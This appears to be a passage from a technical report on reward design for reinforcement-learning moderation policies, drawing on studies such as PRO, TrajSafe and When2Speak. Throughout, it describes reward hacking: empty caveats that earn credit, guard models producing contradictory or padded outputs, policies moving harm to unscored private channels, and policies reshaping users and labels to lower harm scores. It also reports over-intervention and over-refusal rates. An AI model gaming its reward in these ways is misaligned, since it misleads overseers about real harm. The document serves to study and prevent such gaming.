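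A second component, a predictive controller, chooses the weights. It tries many sets of weights on a sample of the previous day's accounts and keeps the set predicted to reduce abuse most while staying within every budget. An operator can therefore specify how much activity the platform may lose instead of guessing how many spam posts one lost post is worth. The weights can also change without retraining the models.

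In randomised experiments in 2023, Wilson and colleagues compared PRO with hand-written rules on about a million accounts each on Instagram and Facebook. They measured abuse by the number of scraping requests, weighted by how much user information the requests returned. This measure fell by 59 percent on Instagram, from 16,700 to 6,830 per account over two weeks, and by 4.5 percent on Facebook. Instagram's rules were crude (disable any account above a threshold), while Facebook's were more sophisticated and the team had put less work into PRO there.

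The experiments measured side effects by counting the days an account was active and the days it filed a bug report. Neither measure got significantly worse on either platform, but this is only limited evidence about innocent users, because they held roughly a tenth of the accounts. The experiments included only accounts that a classifier had flagged, at a threshold where about nine in ten flags were correct. Average active days on Facebook fell by 0.43 percent, which was not statistically significant. If the innocent users were as active as everyone else and accounted for the whole fall, they lost about 4 percent of their active days.

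A budget's effect also depends on how well the system can predict what the budget limits. PRO's error in predicting bug reports on Instagram was 1.13, worse than the 1 it would have scored by always predicting zero. Fewer than three accounts in a thousand filed a report, so PRO had few examples to learn from. The budget for bug reports probably did little to restrain its choices for individual accounts.

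Budgets don't protect the forum policy from its detector either. If locks may reduce speech by at most 0.02 per thread on average, the highest-scoring policy suggests milder wording in 29 of every 30 threads and locks the other. It uses the whole budget because locking still scores slightly better.

### Costs that nobody had counted

Meta's engineers saw signs that PRO was too harsh on people who used Instagram through a mobile web browser. They added a penalty for lost active days on the mobile site and let the controller find new weights. Active days on the mobile site rose by 68 percent, and scraping fell by 12 percent. Wilson and colleagues describe the first result as a 68 percent decrease in user churn, although they measured active days rather than churn. They compared one week before the change with one week after it, without a control group, so other events may have contributed.

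The evidence on text messages is better. PRO could challenge an account by sending a code to its owner's phone, but the reward did not include the cost of these messages. After the team added a term for it, spending on messages fell by 80 percent in a randomised experiment with about 2.5 million accounts, with no significant change in scraping. PRO had other actions that worked about as well, and it now kept the codes for accounts where they were most useful.

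These two cases may be the closest published examples of a deployed intervention policy overusing something that its reward left out. They don't involve PPO or a detector's harm score, but they show that the problem can arise even when a careful team has already included several penalties in the reward. Engineers had to find the omission in both cases, because a system can't optimise a quantity that it doesn't record.

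PRO bases its costs on what happens to accounts after an intervention, which gives them one advantage over a fixed penalty for each intervention. When a bug trapped some Instagram users in an identity check that they couldn't complete, the measured cost of the check rose, and PRO stopped using it within two days. A fixed penalty would not have changed in response to the bug.

The measure of abuse is still a proxy. Analysts and automated tools write rules that identify scraping requests, for instance by the name of the software that sends them. If an action led scrapers to disguise their software, PRO would record a success. Wilson and colleagues report a related case in which some adversaries learned to get past a new warning screen. Their scraping remained visible, so PRO's use of the warning fell from 13 to 4 percent within about a month.

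### A budget for interventions

TrajSafe, the monitor that steers a chatbot's answers, has a reward that counts interventions directly. At each turn of a conversation, it can pass silently or instruct the chatbot to add a caveat, ask about the user's purpose, limit the content, redirect the conversation or refuse. Guo and colleagues trained it with an algorithm adapted from GRPO and this reward for a whole conversation:

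$$R = (1-w)(1-h) + w\,s, \qquad w = 0.5$$

The harm score h comes from a guard model, and s measures whether the number of interventions was appropriate. Let n be the number of turns with an intervention and T the total number of turns. If the simulated user has a harmful goal,

$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & n = 0 \\ 1 & n = 1 \text{ or } 2 \\ \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - 0.3(n-2)\bigr) & n > 2 \end{cases}$$

and if the goal is benign,

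$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & n = 0 \\ 0.3\,(T-n)/T & n > 0. \end{cases}$$

The reward uses the true goal, but the monitor never sees it and has to infer it from the conversation.

In tests with Llama-3.1-8B as the chatbot, TrajSafe reduced the share of malicious conversations with a harmful response from 86.36 to 9.85 percent. Over-refusal in benign conversations rose from 8.90 to 11.64 percent, or four more conversations out of 146. Of the existing guard models that Guo and colleagues tested, the one that did best on malicious conversations still allowed harmful responses in 29.55 percent of them and raised over-refusal to 55.48 percent. An untrained monitor that relied only on instructions intervened in 94 percent of the turns in benign conversations, compared with 5 percent for TrajSafe. Results with two other chatbots were similar. The guard model that scored the conversations was not the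 one used in training, but all the users were simulated.

However, adding a caveat counts as an intervention under the formula, so a single caveat that changes nothing gets full credit for s. The table applies the formula to invented five-turn malicious conversations.

| Monitor's behaviour | Interventions n | Final harm score h | s | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
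| Adds one useless caveat | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Intervenes twice and stops the harm | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Needs five interventions to stop the harm | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

A monitor gets a higher reward for one empty caveat than for five interventions that stop a persistent user. Each intervention after the second reduces the reward by 0.15, so it raises the total only if it lowers the harm score by more than 0.3. With a user who escalates slowly, a monitor might get a higher reward if it stops intervening after two.

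The monitor has to guess the user's goal, which limits this trick. In a benign conversation of five turns, one intervention lowers s from 1 to 0.24 and the reward by 0.38. In a malicious conversation, an empty caveat raises the reward by 0.50. Adding the caveat therefore raises the expected reward when the probability of a malicious goal is above 0.38/0.88, or about 43 percent.

There is no sign that TrajSafe relied on empty caveats. An effective intervention earns both halves of the reward, and harm fell steeply as measured by the separate guard model. With Llama-3.1-8B, TrajSafe intervened in about 40 percent of the turns in malicious conversations, and it intervened twice in the one conversation that Guo and colleagues describe in full. The published averages can't show whether this reflects good judgement or just the budget. Comparing training runs with budgets of one, two and four would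 help.

TrajSafe also intervened more often on harmless material that was unlike its training conversations. It intervened on 12.9 percent of MMLU questions, where it sometimes treated an exam question about a patient as a request for medical advice. MMLU scores fell by less than half a point, so most of these interventions did no damage that the test could detect.

To copy this reward, a forum operator would need to know which threads deserved an intervention. Guo and colleagues knew because they had assigned each simulated user a goal. In real threads, the labels would have to come from people or from another detector, which would make its own errors.

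### Charges for speaking and for staying silent

An agent that is penalized only for unnecessary interventions can avoid the penalty by never intervening. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in an AI assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at every turn whether to speak. The conversations were synthetic, and the assistant's job was to do things like correct facts and define terms, so the study is evidence about timing rather than moderation.

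After training on labelled examples, an 8-billion-parameter model interrupted in 4.4 percent of the turns where it should have stayed silent, but missed 52.1 percent of the turns where it should have spoken. Nama and colleagues then trained it further with GRPO. The main term of the reward was +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, which penalized missed interventions and false interruptions equally. They added a further penalty, c, for false interruptions only, and small bonuses for the right kind of intervention and for speaking slightly early.

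Missed interventions fell to between 18.6 and 21.8 percent, while false interruptions rose to between 19.5 and 22.7 percent. The assistant should have stayed silent in about 87 percent of the test turns. At the middle setting of c, it therefore spoke in about 30 percent of turns, up from about 10 percent, and nearly two-thirds of its interventions were unwarranted.

Oddly, the assistant interrupted much more with an extra penalty for interrupting. Raising c from 0.25 to 1 didn't reduce false interruptions either, which rose from 19.5 to 21.4 percent. The extra penalty can't explain the change, because in a single run without it or the bonuses, the assistant missed 20.1 percent of interventions and interrupted wrongly 21.3 percent of the time.

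The mix of training examples probably can. Nama and colleagues filled half of each batch with turns that called for speech, because the policy had collapsed into permanent silence when batches reflected the real proportions. If p is the probability that a turn in training calls for speech, and the small bonuses are ignored, speaking has the higher expected reward when

$$p > \frac{2 + c}{4 + c}.$$

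This threshold rises only from 0.53 to 0.60 as c goes from 0.25 to 1. But a turn that seems 50 percent likely to call for speech in a balanced batch is only about 13 percent likely to in an ordinary conversation. After correcting for this difference, the assistant should speak whenever the real chance exceeds about 14 percent with the smallest penalty, or 18 percent with the largest.

A moderation team could make the same mistake. Harmful threads are rare, so the team might naturally train on a sample that contains extra ones. The policy would then intervene as if harmful threads were common, even if the penalty for unnecessary interventions seemed reasonable. The team would have to correct either the penalty or the threshold for acting to account for the real proportion of harmful threads. Nama and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold after training.

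### Gaming the added terms

Every term added to a reward relies on a measurement, and a policy can learn to satisfy the measurement without achieving the term's purpose. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on models trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions or label content.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three rewards, using a much larger model to judge how often the responses gamed the reward. The table gives the results for a model with 2 billion parameters.

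| Reward | Gamed responses, clear cases | Gamed responses, ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the form of the response and favours refusal | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Also checks keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Also checks keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 36.7% |

The reliability of the checks mattered more than their number. Checking the answer helped a lot, but adding a check for visual evidence made things worse, especially in ambiguous cases, because a model's output can mention objects without being properly based on the picture. In a separate chart task, Yao and colleagues used a capable model to check whether the evidence matched the image, and gaming fell.

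Using a larger model didn't remove the problem. Under the reward that favoured refusal, a 32-billion-parameter model gave a worse response than before reinforcement learning in 54.9 percent of comparisons. When the reward included the reference answers, this fell to 26.4 percent.

Liu and colleagues found a milder form of reward hacking in language models that judge whether content breaks Meta's rules. They first trained the models using GRPO with a reward for the correct final label. During training, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became empty phrases followed by a verdict. Measured factual errors also fell, but only because shorter explanations contain fewer statements that can be wrong.

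The team then added equally weighted rewards for the right format, for a target length and for reasoning that met written criteria. For one model, the length reward left F1 unchanged at 0.49, and the criteria raised it to 0.61. For another, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.54 with the length reward and to 0.60 with the criteria. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the overall improvement is more certain than the gain from each step. A model can reach a target length by padding, which may be why the length reward didn't help the first model. Criteria about the content of the reasoning are harder to meet with padding, but when another language model applies them, the policy can learn to exploit that model's errors.

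Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a guard model that labels a request as harmful or harmless and explains why. Their system passes the explanation to the chatbot as advice instead of blocking the request, which makes a false alarm less harmful. Rewarding the guard for using the same keywords as a reference explanation led to contradictory outputs. For example, the guard could label a request harmful, give reasons why it was harmless, and still score well. They replaced this reward with a language-model judge that gave a reward of 1 only if the output had exactly one valid label, the label was correct, and the explanation agreed with both the label and the reference.

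Requiring every check to pass prevents a high score on one term from making up for failure on another, as it can in a weighted sum. TrajSafe's empty caveat depends on this kind of compensation. If TrajSafe gave calibration credit only when the harm score also fell, the caveat in the table would receive 0.05 instead of 0.55.

Even with the stricter judge, Huang and colleagues found that over-blocking returned in another form. When the harmless examples used for reinforcement learning resembled those from earlier training, the guard received nearly perfect rewards but then misjudged more of the harmless requests in the test. They then added harmless material from sources the guard had not seen before. The finished guard judged 95 percent of harmless requests correctly, compared with 57 percent for Llama-Guard-3, although it recognised fewer of the harmful ones (86 percent against 96). For the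 forum, this suggests that a policy penalised for blocking legitimate speech should be trained and tested on many kinds of legitimate argument, because one that has learned to leave traffic disputes open may still lock the first heated thread about a school closure.

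## Lower scores with the harm left in place

Once locking a thread carries a penalty, the forum policy switches to suggesting milder wording, which lowers the harm score far more than it lowers the harm itself. Changing the wording is one way to lower a score without removing the harm. A policy could also time its actions to collect more reward, move the harm to places that no detector covers, or change the users and labels that the score depends on. No known study shows a moderation policy trained with PPO doing any of this, though researchers have observed parts of it in other systems.

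### Politer wording

Detectors often miss abuse that contains no insults or slurs, so an action that removes the insults can raise the reward even if the contempt behind them remains.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) lowered a text generator's toxicity scores in three ways: they removed high-scoring documents from its training data, discarded high-scoring outputs, and steered the model away from toxic text as it wrote. When the model continued a harmless prompt 25 times, the chance that at least one continuation scored as toxic on Perspective fell from 44 percent to 1 percent with all three methods combined. Human raters also found the detoxified text less toxic. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2 percent of the outputs that scored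 above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

The scores therefore differed from the raters' judgments, but mostly because the scores overstated harm. The study provides little evidence about hidden hostility, because hostility that a detector misses gets a low score, and Welbl and colleagues deliberately gave their raters extra high-scoring text.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured a different side effect by applying four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and checking its perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times higher on African-American English than on white-aligned English, and another method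 at its strongest setting made it almost 400 times higher. A forum policy could lower its harm score in a similar way, by suggesting "milder" wording mainly to people whose dialect the detector wrongly scores as harmful. The score would fall without any reduction in hostility, because their posts were not hostile to begin with. This is a prediction, as neither study trained a policy by reinforcement learning.

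Later work studies something closer to polite hostility. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) had a language model rephrase toxic tweets instead of removing them, because removal distorts the overall content. In a sample of 5 million political tweets from the US, removing the 3 percent that scored above 0.8 for toxicity changed the content about as much as deleting 4 of 67 topics at random. Rephrasing lowered toxicity with less distortion.

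Their published examples also show what can survive a rewrite. One tweet mockingly thanked the Auschwitz museum for its hospitality to Jews, and the rewrite dropped the obscenity but kept the mockery. Another wanted to put several minorities on an island together. The rewrite gave the groups respectful names and left them on the island. Habibi and colleagues measure how far the overall meaning of the content shifts, and they deliberately take no position on which content is worth keeping. A rewrite that preserves contempt can therefore do well on their measure. (Some rewrites had the opposite fault and reduced a specific accusation to a vague remark.)

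*Text Detoxification* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to this task, using GRPO to train a rewriter to both lower toxicity and preserve meaning, because earlier tools tended to manage only one of the two. The two goals conflict when the meaning is hostile, and a rewrite that expresses the same hostility in polite words could score well on both. This is an inference from the goals rather than a reported result.

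Text with a low toxicity score can still lead to hostility later. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated discussions between language models. The first model to reply was told to be hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. Another step condensed each discussion into a running summary. Every summary scored below the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5, but when later models received only the summary, their replies scored 0.097 higher on average after a hostile start than after a constructive one.

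Nobody had trained the summariser to lower a score, so ordinary compression was enough to bring the score below the threshold while the hostility remained. The effect varied a lot between models. When later models also received the message they were replying to, the gap was 0.140 with GPT-4o mini but only 0.015 with Llama-3.1-8B. The same detector scored both the summaries and the replies, and people may react differently from language models to a polite summary of a quarrel.

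Cleaning the finished summaries only lowered the gap with GPT-4o mini from 0.140 to 0.086. Redacting hostile messages before the summary lowered it to 0.0004, but also hid those messages from the models replying to them. A forum operator could borrow the idea by scoring what users first wrote as well as what they posted after a suggestion. If the reward for suggesting milder wording used the original drafts, it would be 0.50 instead of 0.90. With the penalty for lost speech also in place, warnings would then have the highest reward (0.63). Scoring drafts would stop working once users wrote politely hostile drafts unprompted, and it requires storing text that people decided not to publish.

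A more direct remedy is to score tone and content separately. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, labelled 2,030 memes for incivility, meaning a rude or dismissive tone, and for intolerance, meaning content that attacks groups or pluralism. The two often occurred together, but not always:

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

Thirty-seven percent of the memes were intolerant, and about one in six of those (6 percent of all memes) was civil. A detector that relied on tone would tend to miss the civil but intolerant memes and flag the 13 percent of memes that were rude but tolerant.

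Vision-language models trained only on the usual hateful-or-not label missed harmful memes far more often than they wrongly flagged harmless ones. The new labels narrowed the gap between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate from 74 to 42 percentage points for one model and from 54 to 28 for another, but both still leaned towards missing harm. The memes came from a research benchmark, so these rates aren't estimates for any real platform. If most of a forum policy's reward depended on an intolerance score, changing tone alone would raise its reward less, but the policy could still exploit errors in that score.

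### Waiting for a bigger fall

The reward 1 − h is high for calm threads that never needed help. An operator might therefore prefer to reward the fall in the harm score after each intervention, to try to measure what the policy achieved. Acting at a score of 0.3 and bringing it down to 0.1 then earns 0.2. Waiting until the score reaches 0.8 and bringing it down to 0.2 earns 0.6, three times as much, even though the users go through a worse quarrel and the thread ends at a higher score.

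The policy can also earn the same reward repeatedly. Locking the thread about the street lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.02 and earns a reward of 0.48. Unlocking the thread carries no penalty and lets the quarrel resume, so the policy can then earn another 0.48 by locking it again.

The table compares three rewards on invented histories of a thread, each with a starting score and four later ones.

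| Harm scores over time | Reward for falls only | Reward for falls, charge for rises | 1 − h at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early action: 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Late action: 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Two outbreaks: 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

If only falls count, the worst history earns the most. Charging for rises at the same rate fixes this, because all the scores in between cancel:

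$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (h_t - h_{t+1}) = h_0 - h_T.$$

Repeated cycles no longer add reward. But one outbreak and two outbreaks get the same total, since it depends only on the first and last scores. The plain reward 1 − h ranks all three histories correctly, because every step at 0.8 loses reward.

Discounting makes the timing matter again. With a discount factor γ below 1 and a thread that continues indefinitely, the rises and falls add up to

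$$h_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}h_t.$$

Each step spent at a high score now lowers the total. This reward gives the same ranking of policies as the discounted version of 1 − h.

An operator can reward progress as well as calm without changing which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to do this in its study of shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. In one of its examples, designers rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for progress towards a goal but forgot to penalise movement away from it, and the rider learned to go round in circles. Researchers have therefore observed the repeated-cycle problem in reinforcement learning, but for moderation it remains a prediction.

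Their solution, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state. It then adds this term to the ordinary reward:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over an episode, the added terms cancel in the same way as the rises and falls:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The policy can't change this sum, so any policy that was best under the ordinary reward is still best. With Φ = −h and no discounting, shaping adds 0.3 to every history in the table, so the totals for 1 − h become 3.9, 2.9 and 2.3, and the gaps between them stay the same.

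Setting the final potential to zero matters because leaving it at −h adds an extra penalty for the last score to the total. That penalty rewards the policy for making threads look calm just as the episode ends.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other shaping term of this kind, such as a reward for falls alone, can change the best policy in some environment. But their guarantee preserves the best policy even when the ordinary reward is faulty. If that reward is 1 − h, locking every thread is still the best policy after shaping. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, so two runs that stop early may still produce different behaviour.

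### Harm after the last score

Every training run scores harm for a limited time. Suppose the operator scores each thread for one day after an intervention, and the policy can mute both users for a day. Muting them produces a harm score of 0.02 on the first day, but they come back angrier, and the score is 0.60 on each of the next six days. A warning produces a score of 0.35 every day.

Over one day, the mute earns 0.98 and the warning 0.65. Over the full week, the mute earns 0.98 + 6 × 0.40 = 3.38 and the warning earns 7 × 0.65 = 4.55. A policy trained on one-day scores would learn to mute people, and its reward would never reflect that the quarrel resumes later in the week.

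A longer window solves the problem in this example only if later days count enough toward the score. A discount factor of 0.97 per hour compounds to 0.48 over 24 hours, so the second day counts for less than half as much as the first. At that rate, the mute still scores higher than the warning over the week. The scored window should last longer than the longest temporary intervention, and the operator should check the discount factor's effect over days as well as over single steps.

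*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) simulates a slower kind of harm, in which people become dependent on a chatbot. Each simulated relationship has five stages, from practical use to replacing human relationships, and only the last counts as harmful. At every turn, the chatbot chooses among five kinds of reply. The most engaging reinforces companionship, and the most protective directs the user towards other people.

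The paper compares several ways of choosing a reply. One is a filter that estimates the current stage from the conversation so far and picks the most helpful reply whose risk of causing harm on the next turn is below a limit. Another is a planner that considers several replies ahead and checks the risk over eight turns. The table gives the percentage of conversations that reached the harmful stage, with the planner's risk tolerance set at 5 percent.

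| Setting | Filter on next-turn risk | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protective reply, plans of two replies | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Weaker protective reply, plans of two replies | 17.83 | 2.67 |
| Weaker protective reply, plans of seven replies | 9.00 | 0.17 |

(The filter's figures also change between the last two rows, because its helpfulness roughly matches the planner's in each one.)

Looking ahead had little benefit when a protective reply could easily undo an escalation. Otherwise, the filter let relationships gradually reach stages that were hard to reverse, even though each reply had carried little immediate risk.

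One rule did look ahead, choosing the most helpful reply that kept at least one safe plan available. In the setting with the strong protective reply, it still had no safe option left in 20.7 percent of turns, compared with 5.1 percent for the planner. The rule probably did worse because it kept postponing the protective replies.

This experiment shows that low immediate risk can occur alongside high later harm, but it isn't a case of reward hacking. Picano and Niyato set the filter's rule by hand, and neither method used PPO. The planner had an advantage because the user models in its safety check differed from the simulated users' basic settings by at most 25 percent. Nobody knows how closely real relationships with chatbots follow these five stages, and Picano and Niyato say their model needs testing on long-term data.

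Their way of counting harm would also suit a forum. They count a conversation as harmed once it reaches the harmful stage, even if it later recovers. They found that the number of harmed conversations could keep rising while the average stage stayed level. A forum operator who tracked only the average harm score could miss the same pattern in threads that flare up and then calm down.

### Moving the quarrel elsewhere

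Suppose the forum policy can also suggest that two quarrelling users continue in private messages, which the detector doesn't score. The public thread's harm score falls from 0.50 to 0.05, so the reward is 0.95. The insults may continue in private, or get worse without an audience to restrain the users. We predict that a moderation policy trained on public scores would learn to make this suggestion in every quarrel.

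*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examines whether harm moved after a decision made by people, Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful communities. Many of the members left Reddit. Those who stayed used much less hate speech, and hate speech did not rise significantly in the Reddit communities they moved to. This is evidence against the idea that bans only spread hate speech to other communities, at least within one platform.

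Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active, but in the one formed around support for Donald Trump, signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among the users who moved.

If a banned community posts less but becomes more hostile after moving to another platform, the ban can still reduce total harm, but by less than the original platform's figures suggest. Suppose the community's posts fall by 60 percent after the move, while the hostile share rises from 20 to 30 percent. For every 100 posts before the move, 20 of them hostile, there are now 40 posts, 12 of them hostile. Hostile posts have fallen by 40 percent, but the original platform records a fall of 100 percent because it no longer hosts any of them. A policy trained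 on that platform's scores would get as much credit for the hostile posts that moved as for those that stopped.

When users leave a thread or the platform soon after an intervention, the operator can carry their last harm score forward to the end of the episode. This remedy is crude, but it needs no access to private messages or other platforms. The suggestion to continue in private would then earn 0.50, the same as doing nothing. That is too harsh when a quarrel does end in private, so the policy would learn to make the suggestion too rarely. The operator could adjust the carried-forward score using surveys or reports from users who left, if enough of them responded.

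### Changing the users and the labels

A policy that acts on the same community for months also affects who takes part and how they behave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) studies how a learning system's outputs change its own data. For example, a recommender can improve its predictions by learning what its users like or by changing them until they are easier to predict, and its measure of success may be the same either way.

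Evans and Kasirzadeh called the second possibility user tampering. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), they simulated a recommender of political media trained by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The recommender learned to polarise the simulated users early on, because it could then cater to them more reliably later. This is an observed case of reinforcement learning changing users to gain reward, although the users were simple simulations and the reward came from engagement rather than a harm score.

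A forum's harm score would fall if hostile users learned to phrase their attacks politely, or if blunt but harmless users got tired of warnings and left. A policy that learned from long-run rewards could therefore come to favour actions with these effects. Nobody seems to have tested whether moderation policies do this.

Rewarding only the immediate effect of each action should weaken this incentive, because the policy then gains nothing from changing users in ways that raise later rewards. But Krueger and colleagues found that the incentive can return when an outer process selects among learners by their performance over time. A moderation team could create such a process by accident if it trains several policies on immediate rewards and each month keeps the one whose community has the lowest harm score. This selects for any lasting effect on users that lowers the score, whether the effect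 is good or bad.

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners among several copies of the environment. A learner that changes its users then passes them on to another learner, so it doesn't collect the benefit. A company with many forums could also rotate its policies among them. But moderation is supposed to change people for the better, and rotation would also take away the reward for gradually helping a community to argue more fairly.

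Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2021 that recommender systems should estimate how much they shift users' preferences and be penalized for it. A moderation team using such a penalty would have to specify which shifts it wants. It would also need a way to distinguish users who have become less hostile from users who have learned to hide their hostility, because the harm score alone can't separate the two groups.

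The policy can also affect the detector if the operator retrains the detector on platform data. Suppose the operator uses user reports as labels and treats unreported threads as harmless. At first, readers report 40 percent of threads that contain a certain kind of harassment. The policy then starts suggesting milder wording in these threads, and readers report only 10 percent of them, although the targets suffer just as much. A new detector that accurately predicts reports will score such threads at about 0.10, down from about 0.40. The reward for leaving this harassment alone rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

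After that, the policy has less reason to intervene in these threads, and moderators who rely on the detector's ranking are less likely to read them. The next detector may learn to score the threads even lower. Each version could look accurate in tests against recent reports, because the reports have changed along with it. This prediction depends on where the labels come from.

Having people label a random sample of threads after reading each one in full would break the feedback loop. The sample has to include threads with low scores and no reports. Having the policy take no action in a small random share of threads also helps, because the training data then still include examples of how such quarrels develop when left alone. The drawback is that some of those threads will need help and not get it.

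### Errors in simulated users

Training on live conversations exposes real people to a policy's early mistakes, so developers often train with simulated users, as in TrajSafe. The policy can then raise its reward by exploiting differences between simulated users and real people.

COSMOS, the moderation simulator from *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, shows where such differences can arise. Its designers didn't train a policy in it, so everything here about how a policy would exploit it is a prediction. COSMOS gives a language model 30 user profiles with ages, incomes, political leanings and personality traits. It then runs each discussion twice, once without moderation and once with it, with everything else the same. In the main experiments, every active user writes a post or a comment at each of 50 time steps.

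The simulated users never choose to stay silent, because the designers set the probability of doing nothing to zero to save computation. A real person might respond to a warning by saying less or leaving, but a warned user in the simulation keeps writing at the same rate. Warnings therefore never reduce participation there, however unfair or frequent they are. A policy trained in this simulation could learn to warn people constantly, and even a reward that penalized lost posts wouldn't discourage this.

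Training a policy on total toxicity in the COSMOS simulation would make bans seem more effective than they are in reality. COSMOS can ban users whose toxic posts exceed a set number. When it banned users at their second toxic post, total toxicity in one run fell by 54 percent, but bans this strict also removed an average of 45 percent of all posts, many of them harmless. Together, these figures imply that the average toxicity of the remaining posts fell by only about 16 percent (0.46/0.55 ≈ 0.84), so most of the improvement came from having fewer posts. Banned users also have no other platform to go to in the simulation, so none of the harm can move elsewhere.

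Warnings reach the simulated users as text added to the language model's prompt. Language models learn to follow instructions in their prompts, whereas people can ignore or resent a moderator. A policy that writes its own warnings could in principle find phrases that work as instructions to the model but have little effect on people. In COSMOS, authoritative messages reduced toxicity less on average than messages from a simulated moderator that was free to choose its tone, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. But those messages came from a few fixed prompts, and reinforcement learning would try many more phrasings.

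About 7 percent of the posts and comments were hallucinations, meaning they were unlike anything a user would plausibly write. Hallucinations add some noise to an evaluation, but in training, an action that confused the simulated users could earn a high reward by replacing hostile posts with harmless nonsense.

COSMOS also uses Perspective to decide which posts trigger moderation and to measure whether moderation worked. If a warning led a user to replace an open insult with a veiled one that Perspective missed, the user would escape further moderation and the change would count as an improvement. Using a different detector for the final measurement could reveal some of these cases.

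The designers checked how realistic the simulated users were. They chose the prompt whose toxicity scores best matched a large collection of Reddit comments, and they found similar links between personality and toxicity in the real and simulated data. For instance, less agreeable users were more toxic in both. But these checks only cover how people write when nobody intervenes, so the simulation could still be wrong about how users react to a warning. Training depends on those reactions, and the designers acknowledge that they have not yet compared them with real ones.

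Picano and Niyato's planner uses a partial remedy. It checks every plan against three models of how the user might respond and accepts the plan only if it is safe enough under the worst of them. A moderation team could similarly train its policy on users simulated by several language models and count only the lowest reward. A trick that worked on only one model would then earn little reward. But Picano and Niyato's three models share the same five stages, and simulated users may likewise share the same gaps. If no simulated user can leave the platform, for example, even the lowest reward will be too high for a policy that drives people away. The team would need to measure how real users respond to find such gaps.

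## Scoring with several detectors instead of one

A trick that fools one detector may not fool another, so an operator can score each conversation with several detectors, called an ensemble, and combine their scores into one reward. No known study has trained a moderation policy on an ensemble of harm detectors. The evidence comes from language models, where ensembles have reduced reward hacking but haven't eliminated it, mainly because their members make many of the same mistakes.

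### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. Let $R_i$ be the reward based on detector $i$ alone, and let $k$ be the number of detectors. The rules are the mean, the worst case, and the mean less a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{w}{k}\sum_{i}\,(R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

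The worst-case rule takes the lowest reward, which comes from the detector that finds the most harm. The penalised rule subtracts the variance of the rewards times a weight $w$.

In the forum thread, let each detector's reward be 1 − h − L, which subtracts both the harm score h and the lost speech L. The first detector gives the same harm scores as before. Suppose a second one gives 0.50 for doing nothing, 0.33 for a warning, 0.40 for milder wording and 0.02 for a lock. Its score for milder wording is much closer to the real harm of 0.45 than the first detector's is.

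| Action | Reward from first detector | Reward from second detector | Mean | Worst case | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Warn | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Suggest milder wording | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Lock the thread | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Averaging the detectors' scores cuts the understatement of milder wording's harm from 0.35 to 0.20, but milder wording still scores better than warnings. Using the worst-case score instead puts warnings, the best action, ahead.

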